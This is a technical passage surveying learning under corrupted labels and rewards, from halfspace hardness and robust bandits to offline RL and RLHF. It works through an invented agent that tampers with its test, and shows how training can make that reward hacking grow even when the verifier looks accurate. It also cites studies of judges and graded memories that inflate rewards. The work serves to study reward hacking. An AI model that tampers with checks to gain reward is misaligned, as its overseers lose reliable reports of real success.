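A learner with limited time often cannot search for the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest examples. If the official's rule has the form "a smuggler shows all of the following signs" and there are 100 possible signs, she has 2¹⁰⁰ rules to compare.

Angluin and Laird proved that no fast algorithm can find the best-fitting rule for every data set of this kind unless P = NP. Deciding whether guards at k junctions of a road network could watch every road is NP-hard. One can translate the network into a set of records such that some rule has at most k disagreements exactly when k guards are enough. A fast algorithm for finding the best-fitting rule would therefore solve the guard problem too.

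Such rules can still be learned efficiently from randomly flipped labels. Diochnos describes a fast method that works without looking for the best fit. It starts with all the signs and uses statistics from many records to drop those that real smugglers often lack.

A general method from Kearns and Li also lets fast learners tolerate a little malicious noise. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes how it runs the learner many times on separate samples and uses fresh examples to select the best result. If the learner needs 1,000 examples and 0.5% are corrupted, about one sample in 150 will be entirely clean, so a few hundred runs will probably include one. But the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the noise rate. Blanc, Huang and colleagues say the method can handle a noise rate on the order of (log m)/m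 for a learner that needs m examples, which is far below the statistical limit when m is large.

Most research on the computational limits concerns halfspaces, which are rules that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. A computer can learn them from clean data in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. The same is true with random classification noise if there are only two labels. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise*, found that with three labels, no efficient algorithm can learn from such noisy data using only averages over the data, as most known methods do. This holds even if the learner knows the probability with which each label turns into each other one. A modest number of examples still contains enough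 information, but the noise can make examples of one class look like a mixture of the others. With 100 labels and 1% noise, efficient algorithms that use only averages can't do noticeably better than guessing.

For Massart noise with two labels, efficient algorithms can reduce disagreement with the observed labels to about η, the upper limit on the flip probability. This may be a poor result if most labels are flipped much less often than η allows. Suppose the flip probability is 0.2 for a tiny group of instances and zero for all others. The true rule then disagrees with almost no labels, but the algorithms still guarantee only that disagreement will be at most about 20%. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can, in general, guarantee disagreement below the order of η. The proof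 assumes that Learning with Errors, the problem of detecting a hidden pattern in slightly wrong equations, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

Learning is harder still under agnostic noise, where the adversary picks the false labels in advance. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, showed under a similar assumption that an efficient algorithm may do hardly better than a coin toss even when some halfspace fits nearly all of the data. This holds whatever form of rule the algorithm produces.

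These are worst cases over all distributions of inputs, and learning is much easier when the inputs are well behaved. Suppose the inputs follow a multidimensional bell curve and the threshold is zero. If the best halfspace disagrees with a share opt of the labels, a polynomial-time algorithm can find one that disagrees with at most a constant multiple of opt. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can in general get within a small additive margin of opt, again assuming that Learning with Errors is hard. This margin shrinks only slowly as the number of features d grows, a little faster than 1/√log d. Earlier proofs needed halfspaces with nonzero thresholds, so they left open whether halfspaces with threshold zero were easier to learn.

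*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm of this sort for inputs made up of independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. Earlier methods with comparable accuracy took time exponential in a power of 1/ε. The new algorithm works even under nasty noise, with an error that is at most a fixed power of η plus a small ε. But for label errors alone, the proof gives an exponent of only 1/25. Even without its constant factor, the bound is 0.83 at a contamination rate of 1%, which is worse than a coin toss, and it drops below one half only when fewer than about three labels in 100 million are wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think a better exponent may be possible.

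All of these faster algorithms depend on assumptions about the inputs or the noise that may be false for a given data set. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that checks the data, then either rejects them or returns a rule with a certificate that the rule is nearly the best available. If the inputs follow a bell curve and the labels have Massart noise, the algorithm will probably accept the data. If they don't, any certificate it issues is still very likely to be valid. For halfspaces with arbitrary thresholds, its running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial, which seems unavoidable. But the certificate is based on how often rules disagree with the observed labels, so if an adversary has relabelled a whole group of travellers to make a false rule fit the records perfectly, the algorithm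 can certify that rule.

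## Corrupted rewards when the learner chooses its actions

A learner that chooses its own actions collects its data as it goes, and it loses some reward each time it tries a poor action. Most theorems for this setting therefore bound the total reward lost during learning, not just the error at the end.

In the simplest model, the multi-armed bandit, the learner takes one of K actions in each of T rounds and receives a random reward whose average depends only on the action. The gap of an action a, written Δ(a), is how far its average true reward falls below the best action's. The learner's regret is the sum of the gaps of the actions it took over the T rounds. A good algorithm's regret grows much more slowly than T, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

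The tampering agent from the invented example faces a bandit with three actions. An honest attempt has a gap of 0, while a lazy attempt and tampering each have a gap of 0.9. With its starting probabilities, the agent makes about 700 lazy or tampering attempts in 1,000 tasks, for a regret of about 630. Regret must be measured in true reward here, because tampering would have no gap in observed reward.

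### Corruption fixed before the learner draws its action

Click fraud is one motivation for the model that Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced. A website learns which advertisements people click on, while a competitor's program makes searches that bring up a particular advertisement and never clicks on it. Each round of the model has four steps:

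1. The learner settles on a probability for each action.
2. Chance determines a true reward for every action.
3. The adversary, who knows these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds, changes any rewards it likes.
4. The learner draws its action and sees the possibly changed reward for that action alone.

The corruption in a round is the largest change to any action's reward, and the corruption budget C limits the total over all rounds.

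The adversary has to change an action's reward before the learner's action is drawn, so the change uses up budget even if the learner takes a different action. This doesn't protect a learner that follows a fixed rule, because the adversary can work out the next action and lower the best action's reward only when the learner is about to try it. If the learner randomises, the adversary also has to spend budget on many rounds in which the learner doesn't see the change.

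A small amount of corruption can mislead standard algorithms. Active arm elimination, for example, tries all the actions in turn and permanently discards an action once it looks clearly worse than another. An adversary can make it discard the best action by corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to log T, which is tiny compared with T. The learner can't correct this mistake because it never tries that action again.

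To remedy this, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the algorithm, one fast and one slow. If the total corruption C is 100, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/100 in each round and the fast copy otherwise. On average, only about one of the 100 units of corruption falls in the slow copy's rounds, so its data is almost clean. The slow copy takes about 100 times as long to reach a conclusion, but whenever it discards an action, the fast copy must discard it too. If C is unknown, the learner runs a series of copies, each used half as often as the one before, so that at least one is slow enough for the actual amount of corruption.

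In their guarantee, C multiplies the ordinary regret. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improved this to an added term of order KC, again without needing to know C. Their algorithm never discards an action for good. It works in increasingly long phases, tries the apparently bad actions a few times in each, and bases its choices only on the previous phase, so early corruption cannot affect its choices permanently. On the hardest uncorrupted problems, regret is already of order √(KT), so corruption makes little difference until C reaches about √(T/K). With K = 10 actions and T = 1,000,000 rounds, that is about 316 units, or 0.03% of the rounds if each corruption is as large as possible.

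Some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. Suppose two actions have expected rewards that differ by 1, and the adversary uses its budget to make them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average.

### Corruption that depends on the action

Corruption is weak if its size is fixed before the learner draws its action, as in the model above, and strong if its size depends on the action drawn. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows two equivalent ways to look at the difference.

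Strong and weak adversaries can be distinguished in two ways. The first is by what the adversary sees. A strong adversary chooses the corruption after seeing the learner's action, and a weak one chooses it beforehand. The second is by how the total corruption is measured. An adversary that reacts to the action could instead choose in advance a function ε(a) that gives the change it would make if the learner took action a. Both kinds of adversary then do the same thing, and only the measure differs. The weak measure, C∞, adds up the largest value of |ε(a)| in each round, whether or not the learner took that action. The strong measure, C, adds up |ε(a)| only for the actions the learner took.

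The second view suits tampering because it needs no opponent who watches the agent. In the invented example, ε is 1 for tampering and 0 for the other two actions in every round. Over 1,000 tasks, C∞ is 1,000 even if the agent never tampers, so any guarantee in terms of C∞ is vacuous. C is the number of times the agent tampers, which is about ten at the start. A guarantee in terms of C could be informative if C stays small, but here the agent's own choices determine C.

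Liu and colleagues work out how much both kinds of corruption increase regret in linear bandits. In a linear bandit, d numbers describe each action, and the action's average true reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights, so trying one action gives the learner information about others. The table shows the lowest regret an algorithm can guarantee, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the last row, an adversary may also change the true weights from round to round.

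| Problem | Weak corruption | Strong corruption |
|---|---|---|
| K unrelated actions | √(KT) + C∞ | √(KT) + KC |
| Linear bandit, fixed weights | d√T + √d·C∞ | d√T + dC |
| Linear bandit, changing weights | d√T + √d·C∞ | d√T + dC |

The first term in each entry is the reward lost while learning from clean rewards. Divided by T, it shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the average loss per round becomes negligible. The second term is the reward lost to corruption. If d is 100, each unit of strong corruption can reduce the learner's true reward by on the order of 100 units, and each unit of weak corruption by on the order of 10.

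An example with unrelated actions shows how one unit of corruption can reduce the learner's total reward by much more than one unit. Suppose one action always earns 1 and nine others earn nothing. A strong adversary with a budget of 50 replaces the first 50 rewards of the good action with 0. To be sure of finding that action, the learner has to try every action 51 times, which can waste more than 450 rounds. A weak adversary uses one unit of its budget in every round in which it sets the good action's reward to 0, even when the learner tries something else, so its budget runs out after 50 rounds.

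Only a learner that randomises can benefit from weak corruption. Liu and colleagues prove that an adversary can force regret of order d√T + d·C∞ on any deterministic algorithm, because it knows which action the learner will choose and can set ε(a) to zero for every other action. Earlier algorithms used a set of probabilities to plan how many times to try each action. Their algorithm instead uses the same probabilities to draw an action at random in every round, and this small change is enough to reach the better bound.

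The learner also needs more prior knowledge to handle strong corruption than weak corruption. It can achieve almost the same guarantee against weak corruption without knowing C∞. Under strong corruption, however, no algorithm can keep its regret proportional to an unknown C for all values of C at once. The learner can instead assume a corruption budget of √T, which gives a regret of order √T + C² for a fixed d. Over a million rounds, this guarantee is meaningless once C exceeds about 1,000, or 0.1% of T.

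Liu and colleagues had an algorithm for changing weights under strong corruption, but the first term of its bound was too large by a factor of √d. The last entry in the table, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026), removed that factor. The difficulty came from a standard way of estimating rewards. If the learner takes an action with probability 0.01, it multiplies the reward by 100 each time it takes that action, to make up for the rounds in which it didn't see the action's reward. A strong adversary can wait for those rare rounds and shift the estimate by 100 with a single unit of corruption. A weak adversary would have to corrupt about 100 rounds for each one in which the learner takes the action, which cancels the advantage of the large multiplier.

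The tampering agent starts out in this situation, since all its false rewards come from an action it takes with probability 0.01. Di and Gu's algorithm gives each action its own limit on how far a single reward can move the estimates, and this limit isn't larger for rarer actions. But the learner still has to know C, and for general sets of actions the method takes time exponential in d.

The assumption that C is small is easier to justify for an outside attacker than for tampering. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who change rewards to make an agent follow a policy of their choice. An attack needs little corruption if the attacker can leave the rewards for the chosen policy unchanged and make every alternative look worse. Once the agent follows that policy, the attacker has almost no rewards left to change, so the average corruption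 per round approaches zero. In some problems this is impossible, because the actions share features and the attacker cannot make the alternatives look worse without affecting the chosen policy too. A successful attack then needs total corruption proportional to T, even if the learner has no special defences. Tampering always needs this larger amount, because the agent gets another false reward every time it takes the tampering action.

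### Errors that are small for good actions

A corruption budget treats all errors of the same size alike, but an error does no lasting harm if a bad action still looks bad afterwards. Liu and colleagues examine a condition called gap-dependent misspecification, which says that the error for each action is at most a fraction ρ of its gap:

|error(a)| ≤ ρ·Δ(a), with ρ < 1.

The best action has a gap of zero, so its reward must be exactly right. Liu and colleagues apply the condition to learners that see correct rewards but fit them with a slightly wrong linear model. One can also apply it to the difference between observed and true reward.

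Tampering in the invented example fails the condition. Its error is 1.0 and its gap is only 0.9, so ρ would have to be at least 1.11. If tampering instead earned partial credit, an observed reward of 0.5, the error would be 0.5 and ρ about 0.56, which satisfies the condition. The observed reward for tampering would then be 0.4 lower than for an honest attempt, and a learner that maximized only observed reward would stop tampering. While it was learning, its true regret would be at most 2.25 times its observed regret, because each act of tampering lowers true reward by 0.9 and observed reward by 0.4.

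With three actions, any ρ below 1 is good enough, since the learner can try each of them many times. Linear bandits can have more actions than there are rounds, and then the condition has to be stricter. Under the condition, the total corruption C is at most ρ times the regret. Leaving out constants and logarithms again, substituting this into the bound for strong corruption gives

regret ≤ d√T + dρ·regret.

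If dρ is at most ½, the regret is at most 2d√T, with no separate term for corruption. Liu and colleagues turn this idea into a method that works with any corruption-robust algorithm. The method requires ρ to be at most ½, which would exclude the partial-credit example, and usually requires it to be much smaller.

They also give a specialised algorithm for linear bandits that tolerates ρ up to the order of 1/√d, and prove that no algorithm can tolerate much more. This disproved an earlier conjecture that some constant ρ could be tolerated for every d. The actual tolerance may be very small, because the proof requires ρ ≤ 1/(64√d), which is about 0.0016 for d = 100.

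The same reasoning extends to tasks with several steps, where the condition applies to whole policies. The expected total error along a policy's path must be at most ρ times the policy's shortfall in reward. The model can meet this condition even if it is badly wrong about situations that only poor policies reach.

### Corruption of a random or fixed share of the data

A fixed corruption budget affects a share of the data that shrinks toward zero as T grows. Other models allow a constant share of the data to be corrupted, and the learner then has to accept some loss in every round.

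Chen and colleagues extend their regression method to contextual bandits, where the learner sees a description of the situation before it acts. After the learner has chosen, a coin with probability η of heads determines whether the round is corrupted. If it is, the adversary, who has seen the action, can report any reward. In the long run, the average loss per round is of order

ση√(K log(1/η)),

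where σ is the random variation in clean rewards. With three actions, σ = 0.1 and 1% corruption, this comes to about 0.004, before constants. As with regression, the range of possible rewards doesn't appear in it.

This adversary can base its false reward on the action, but it can't choose which rounds to corrupt, because the coin flip determines those. If it could choose them, the earlier impossibility result for chosen positions would apply.

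In a Markov decision process, the learner's actions also affect its next situation, or state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 for γ = 0.99.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, let an adversary interfere in a share ε of all training episodes. It sees each action and can replace both the reward and the next state. They show that for every algorithm there is a problem in which, with probability at least ¼, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by

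ε / (2(1 − γ)),

however much data it collects. The proof is similar to Kearns and Li's, with two decision processes that have no good policy in common in place of two rules. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the shortfall is 0.5 out of a possible 100.

Existing algorithms do not come close to this limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient, a standard training method, has a shortfall proportional to √ε if all false rewards lie between 0 and 1. For false rewards of any size, they add a filter that removes outliers and prove a shortfall proportional to ε^¼. Both results assume that training episodes start from a sufficiently wide range of states and actions.

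They also tested the filter on six simulated robots, with 1% of episodes corrupted. The attacker reversed the sign of the rewards in those episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. A widely used method failed completely without the filter, but with it did as well as on clean data. With a factor of 100, the unfiltered method taught a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to run backwards. On the hardest task, though, the unfiltered method coped with factors of up to 4, and the filter was better at detecting corrupted episodes when the false rewards were larger. The filter would have little evidence of corruption in the invented example, where a false reward is 1, the same as the reward for a correct solution.

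Q-learning is another standard method. It estimates, for each action in each state, the total reward the learner can expect if it takes that action and then behaves as well as possible. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) makes Q-learning robust to rewards that are corrupted independently with probability ε. For each action in each state, the algorithm computes a trimmed mean of all the rewards so far, which limits the influence of the highest and lowest values. It also rejects any estimate outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate.

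The error falls in proportion to 1/√T until it reaches a floor of order √ε, and Maity and Mitra prove that no algorithm can avoid a floor of this order. The floor is higher than the one for bell-shaped data, which was proportional to the contamination rate ε, because the clean rewards here need only have a finite variance. A few of them may therefore be extreme, and the learner cannot tell these from false ones.

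The guarantee applies to data from a fixed policy that tries every action in every state, and it weakens if the policy takes some actions very rarely. Trimming also requires false rewards to be a minority for each action. For example, if all ten rewards for tampering are falsely recorded as 1, their trimmed mean is still 1.

### Learning from a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on existing records, such as the past decisions of doctors or drivers, and takes no actions while it trains. The share of corrupted records stays fixed as the policy improves, but the learner can't collect more data about an action it is unsure of.

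*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary who can inspect the records and replace a share ε of them. If there are 100 combinations of state and action, at least one accounts for no more than 1% of the records. With ε = 0.5%, the adversary can falsify at least half of that combination's records and shift its average reward by 0.5. In general, for tasks with H steps and d features, the unavoidable shortfall is of order dHε. It grows with d because the learner has to estimate many separate averages and the adversary can attack whichever has the least data.

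The tolerable rate of corruption thus depends on how well the data cover the possible combinations. When each combination has its own estimate, the coverage ξ is the share of records that belong to the rarest one. The offline guarantee has an error proportional to ε/ξ and gives no useful bound once ε exceeds ξ. If the tampering agent's first 1,000 tasks served as a data set, ten records (1%) would involve tampering, and all ten would have false rewards. Both ε and ξ would then be 0.01, and the guarantee would already give no useful bound.

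Where coverage is poor, Zhang and colleagues use pessimism, which means lowering an action's estimate more when it is more uncertain. A simple version scores each action by the lowest average reward its records allow. Suppose the learner knows that up to ten of the 1,000 rewards (1%) may be false. All ten rewards for tampering could be false, so tampering scores 0. Honest attempts earned 270 rewards in 300 tries, so they score 260/300, or 0.87, even if ten of those rewards are false. The learner therefore chooses honest attempts, even though it does not know which rewards are false.

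This depends on knowing ε. If the learner allowed for only one false reward, it would choose tampering, which would score 9/10, over honest attempts, which would score slightly less at 269/300. Zhang and colleagues prove that without good coverage, no offline algorithm can adapt to an unknown ε. An algorithm can be fooled if it assumes too little corruption, and it gives up reward needlessly if it assumes too much.

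Developers often train language models on human preferences instead of numerical rewards. People compare two outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) considers data in which an attacker has altered a share ε of the comparisons. Its method fits the reward model while leaving out the share ε of comparisons that the model explains worst, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. The method then looks for a policy that does well under every reward model that remains plausible.

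Coverage again determines how much this achieves. The shortfall is nearly proportional to ε if the data cover everything well, and to √ε or ε^¼ under two weaker assumptions. For ε = 0.01, these factors are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, each multiplied by terms that grow with task length and the number of features.

If the learner collects comparisons while it acts, a budget of false labels takes the place of a fixed share. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let an adversary see each correct label and then flip it, up to C times in T episodes. Their learner gives less weight to a comparison if it involves features about which it still knows little, since a false label would do the most damage there. It sets this weight before it sees the label. The learner's objective is its average reward in the worst share α of cases, as might suit a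 task where rare failures are serious. The regret is of order

(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

where κ measures how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward. Concentrating on rare bad outcomes makes false labels more harmful, because a few of them can change which outcomes count as bad. With α = 0.05 instead of 1, the bound's clean-learning term grows by a factor of about 4.5, and the cost of each flipped label grows by a factor of 20.

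## Why a small average rate of tampering guarantees little

The guarantees for learners that act depend on a contamination rate η or a corruption budget C, each of which combines the corruption across all actions into one number. With tampering, how the corruption is distributed across actions matters more than the total. Let η(a) be the probability that a reward is false given that the agent took action a. The average contamination rate is the average of η(a), weighted by how often the policy takes each action. An average of 1% can mean 1% for every action, or 100% for an action the agent takes 1% of the time and 0% for all others.

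### The same 1%, spread evenly or concentrated

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a coin decides when an adversary may replace one. The coin lands heads with probability η whatever the agent does. An action with a mean true reward of μ then has a mean observed reward somewhere between (1 − η)μ and (1 − η)μ + η. To make a worse action overtake one that is better by Δ, the adversary's best plan is to report 1 for the worse action and 0 for the better one whenever the coin allows. This works only if η is greater than (1 − η)Δ, which means

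Δ < η/(1 − η).

At η = 1%, the threshold is about 0.0101, so with enough data, a learner that picks the action with the highest observed average loses at most about 0.01 of true reward per task. Kearns and Li's minimum error under malicious noise has the same form for a similar reason, since the false records have to outweigh the true ones.

In the invented example, tampering ranks above the honest attempt even though its true reward is 0.9 lower, a gap about 89 times the threshold. If a coin flip decided whether each reward was corrupted, regardless of the action, it would have to corrupt more than 47% of rewards to allow this reversal. An average rate of 1% is enough here because η(a) is 1 for tampering and 0 for the other two actions.

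The budget C, which here counts the agent's own acts of tampering, has a related weakness. With three unrelated actions, the regret bound for strong corruption includes a term of order 3C, while the worst possible regret over T tasks in this example is 0.9T. Ignoring constants, the bound guarantees nothing once the agent has tampered in 30% of its tasks. To use the bound, one must first show that the agent will tamper less often than that, which is most of what the bound was supposed to establish.

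### Constant error rates and the sign of J

There is a setting in which even large error rates do little lasting harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the training of language models with a verifier, a program or model that gives each output a reward of 1 or 0. A set of tests for computer code is one example. Their verifier makes two kinds of error. It rewards a wrong output with probability δ₊ (a false positive) and withholds the reward from a correct one with probability δ₋ (a false negative). Both probabilities stay constant, and they depend only on whether the output is correct. One number then summarises the verifier's quality:

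J = 1 − δ₊ − δ₋.

Youden's index, J, is a verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that rewards wrong outputs as often as correct ones, and negative for one that rewards wrong outputs more often than correct ones. If the false positive and false negative rates are both η, J is 1 − 2η, the factor by which random label noise shrinks the differences between hypotheses.

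A correct output receives an average reward of 1 − δ₋ and a wrong one receives δ₊, so the average rewards differ by J. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Subtracting the average leaves the difference unchanged, and dividing by σ makes it J/σ.

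Now let p be the probability of a wrong output, and let the model control it through an adjustable score z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Wrong outputs occur with probability p, and each moves z by 1 − p times its normalised reward. Correct outputs occur with probability 1 − p, and each moves z by −p times its normalised reward. Together they change z in proportion to −p(1 − p)J/σ. A small change in z changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p), so with a learning rate α,

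dp/dt = −α (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, whatever the current policy. If J is positive, wrong outputs become rarer and eventually vanish. If J is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong outputs, and if J is negative, wrong outputs replace correct ones. Noise that leaves J positive changes only the speed of training. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. When they randomly flipped rewards in training runs, the boundary between improvement and decline was near J = 0, as predicted.

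This is a mean-field result, meaning it replaces the random sample of outputs in each step with its average. Real training fluctuates around the predicted path, but less so when each group contains more outputs.

By this standard, the tampering agent starts with an excellent verifier. Its test rewards every correct output. Of the 730 wrong outputs in 1,000 tasks, the test rewards only the ten that come from tampering, so the false positive rate is 1.4% and J is 0.99.

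But the derivation assumed that all wrong outputs have the same chance of a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes random errors, which depend only on whether the output is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on a property of the output such as its format or a keyword. A policy may learn to cause systematic errors but not random ones. The survey concludes that the structure of the errors affects training more than their rate does. The formula with J describes only random errors.

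### Training the agent that tampers once in a hundred attempts

The invented example shows what changes when the policy can cause the error. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every action by e^(step size × mean observed reward), and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Rad and colleagues derive this rule, known as exponential weights, as the best compromise in each step between higher reward and staying close to the current policy. After many steps, the probability of each action is proportional to

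(starting probability) × e^(s × mean observed reward),

where s is the step size times the number of steps. At s = 6, for example, the honest attempt has a weight of 0.30 × e^5.4, or 66.4. Tampering has 0.01 × e^6, or 4.0, and the lazy attempt still has 0.69. Dividing each by their total of 71.1 gives the second row of the table.

| s | Honest | Lazy | Tampering share | Observed reward | True reward | J |
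|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 93.4% | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 34 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Early training looks successful because the agent stops making lazy attempts and its true reward triples. Tampering becomes nearly six times as common, but honest attempts still outnumber it by about 16 to 1.

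Once the lazy attempts are gone, the remaining choice is between an honest attempt, which earns 0.9, and tampering, which earns 1. The odds of tampering against an honest attempt start at 1 to 30 and grow by a factor of e^(0.1s), so they are even when s is 10 × ln 30, or 34. Each tenfold cut in the starting share of tampering delays even odds by about 23 units of s, so an agent that began by tampering once in 100,000 attempts would still reach them at about s = 103. If the tasks are evenly spread over the training run up to s = 100, the original agent tampers in about 66% of them, more than twice the share at which the regret bound becomes empty.

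The observed reward rises throughout training. True reward peaks at 0.84 when s is about 6.4 and then falls, although J is 0.63 at the peak and stays above zero. Rad and colleagues note that error rates may drift as the policy changes, but say that their equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment. This is true if all wrong outputs are equally likely to earn a reward at that moment. In the example, tampering always earns a reward and a lazy attempt never does, and the sign of J gives the wrong direction from s = 6.4 onwards.

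*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to reinforcement learning. A training step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor. For any fixed property of outputs, called a trait, the change in its average equals the covariance between the trait and that factor. In one of the paper's simulations, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality. A trait that tended to accompany high quality became more common even though it did not affect the reward, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

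True reward can be treated as such a trait. Under exponential weights, its rate of change with s is the covariance, across actions, between mean observed and mean true reward. In the example this comes to

0.9 × (share of honest attempts) × (0.9 − average observed reward).

The agent's true reward therefore rises until its average observed reward passes 0.9. After that, honest attempts earn less than average, so training makes them rarer.

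J does not capture this because it compares outputs, while the agent chooses between actions. A correct output always earns 1, which no wrong output can beat, but the agent cannot choose to produce a correct output. It can only choose between an honest attempt, which fails one time in ten, and tampering, which never fails. At s = 34, the covariance between observed and true reward is about +0.023 across single outputs and −0.023 across actions. The two differ because the covariance across outputs includes chance variation among honest attempts, which this agent cannot control.

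A real model may tamper less, because training can also improve its honest attempts. If honest attempts had succeeded every time from the start, the odds of tampering would have stayed at 1 to 30, and tampering would have levelled off at about 3%. Tampering has an advantage only on tasks that the agent cannot reliably solve.

Other verifiers' error rates also change with the policy, so a rate measured before training is out of date once the policy has learned from the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that works without a reference answer and correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when a stronger model wrote them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak judge scored medical answers against lists of criteria, and the rate at which it wrongly gave credit rose during training by about 25 percentage points, from near 39%.

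### When accepted errors gain on correct answers

Exponential weights treat rare and common actions alike. But in plain gradient ascent, the usual way to adjust a model's parameters, an action that the policy seldom takes has little influence on the update, so rare tampering may at first become less likely relative to honest attempts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when tampering becomes more likely relative to honest attempts.

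They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p now be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and q the hacked share, the fraction of accepted outputs that are hacks. The probability of a correct output is p(1 − q). Exact gradient ascent never lowers p, but it can raise q at the same time, and the policy then produces fewer correct outputs if

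p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the correctness lost because hacks make up more of the accepted outputs, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more outputs overall.

To find out when q rises, Moya and colleagues compare three directions in the space of the model's parameters. Moving along g raises the log-probability of correct outputs fastest, and h and n do the same for hacks and for rejected outputs. The reward gradient points from n towards the average direction of the accepted outputs, which lies a fraction q of the way from g to h. The hacked share grows if this gradient favours hacks over correct outputs, which is the case exactly when

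(h − g)·(g − n) + q|h − g|² > 0.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that make the model prefer correct outputs to rejected ones also make it prefer hacks to correct ones. This could happen if confident, well-formatted answers pass more often and hacks are the most confident and best formatted. Leakage can also be negative and discourage hacks. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, so the more common they are, the more strongly training reinforces them.

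Suppose the agent in the invented example has one adjustable score per action. The leakage is then the negative of the fraction of rejected outputs that are lazy attempts, −690/720 = −0.96. The hack bias is twice the hacked share, 2 × 10/280 = 0.07. The sum is negative, so the hacked share falls at first under plain gradient ascent. Training mostly moves probability away from lazy attempts, and honest attempts gain most of it because they are more common than hacks.

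This protection disappears as the agent improves. Once lazy attempts are rare, most of the rejected outputs are honest attempts that failed, so rejections no longer favour honest attempts over tampering. If tampering has fallen to 0.5% of all attempts and lazy attempts to 0.1%, the leakage is −0.010 and the hack bias is 0.011, so the hacked share begins to grow. Lazy attempts always become rarer relative to tampering in this example, so this growth eventually begins, and the early decline in tampering is poor evidence that it will stay rare.

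Moya and colleagues simulated a problem in which the policy also sees a context before choosing. They started with hacked shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and recorded each run for a limited time. From 0.1, correctness and observed reward both improved. From 0.3, correctness improved and then declined, and from 0.5 it declined throughout. The starting share affected the results here, but no single value is safe in general, because leakage depends on how the model represents its outputs. The condition also describes only the current point in training. The three directions change as training continues, so a hacked share that grows now may stop growing later.

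### Agents that learn from their own graded memories

Errors can also compound when the model's parameters never change. Some agents store each finished task in memory with their own grade for it, and consult similar cases for each new task. If an agent gives a wrong solution a good grade, that solution becomes an example to follow in similar tasks.

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, model this loop with four numbers. The agent fails a share e₀ of its tasks when none of the memories it trusts are wrong. If a share m of them are wrong, its failure rate rises to e = e₀ + κm. It gives a good grade to a share ℓ of its wrong solutions and a share v of its correct ones, and only solutions with good grades enter the trusted memory. Among the new entries, the share that is wrong is

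eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)v).

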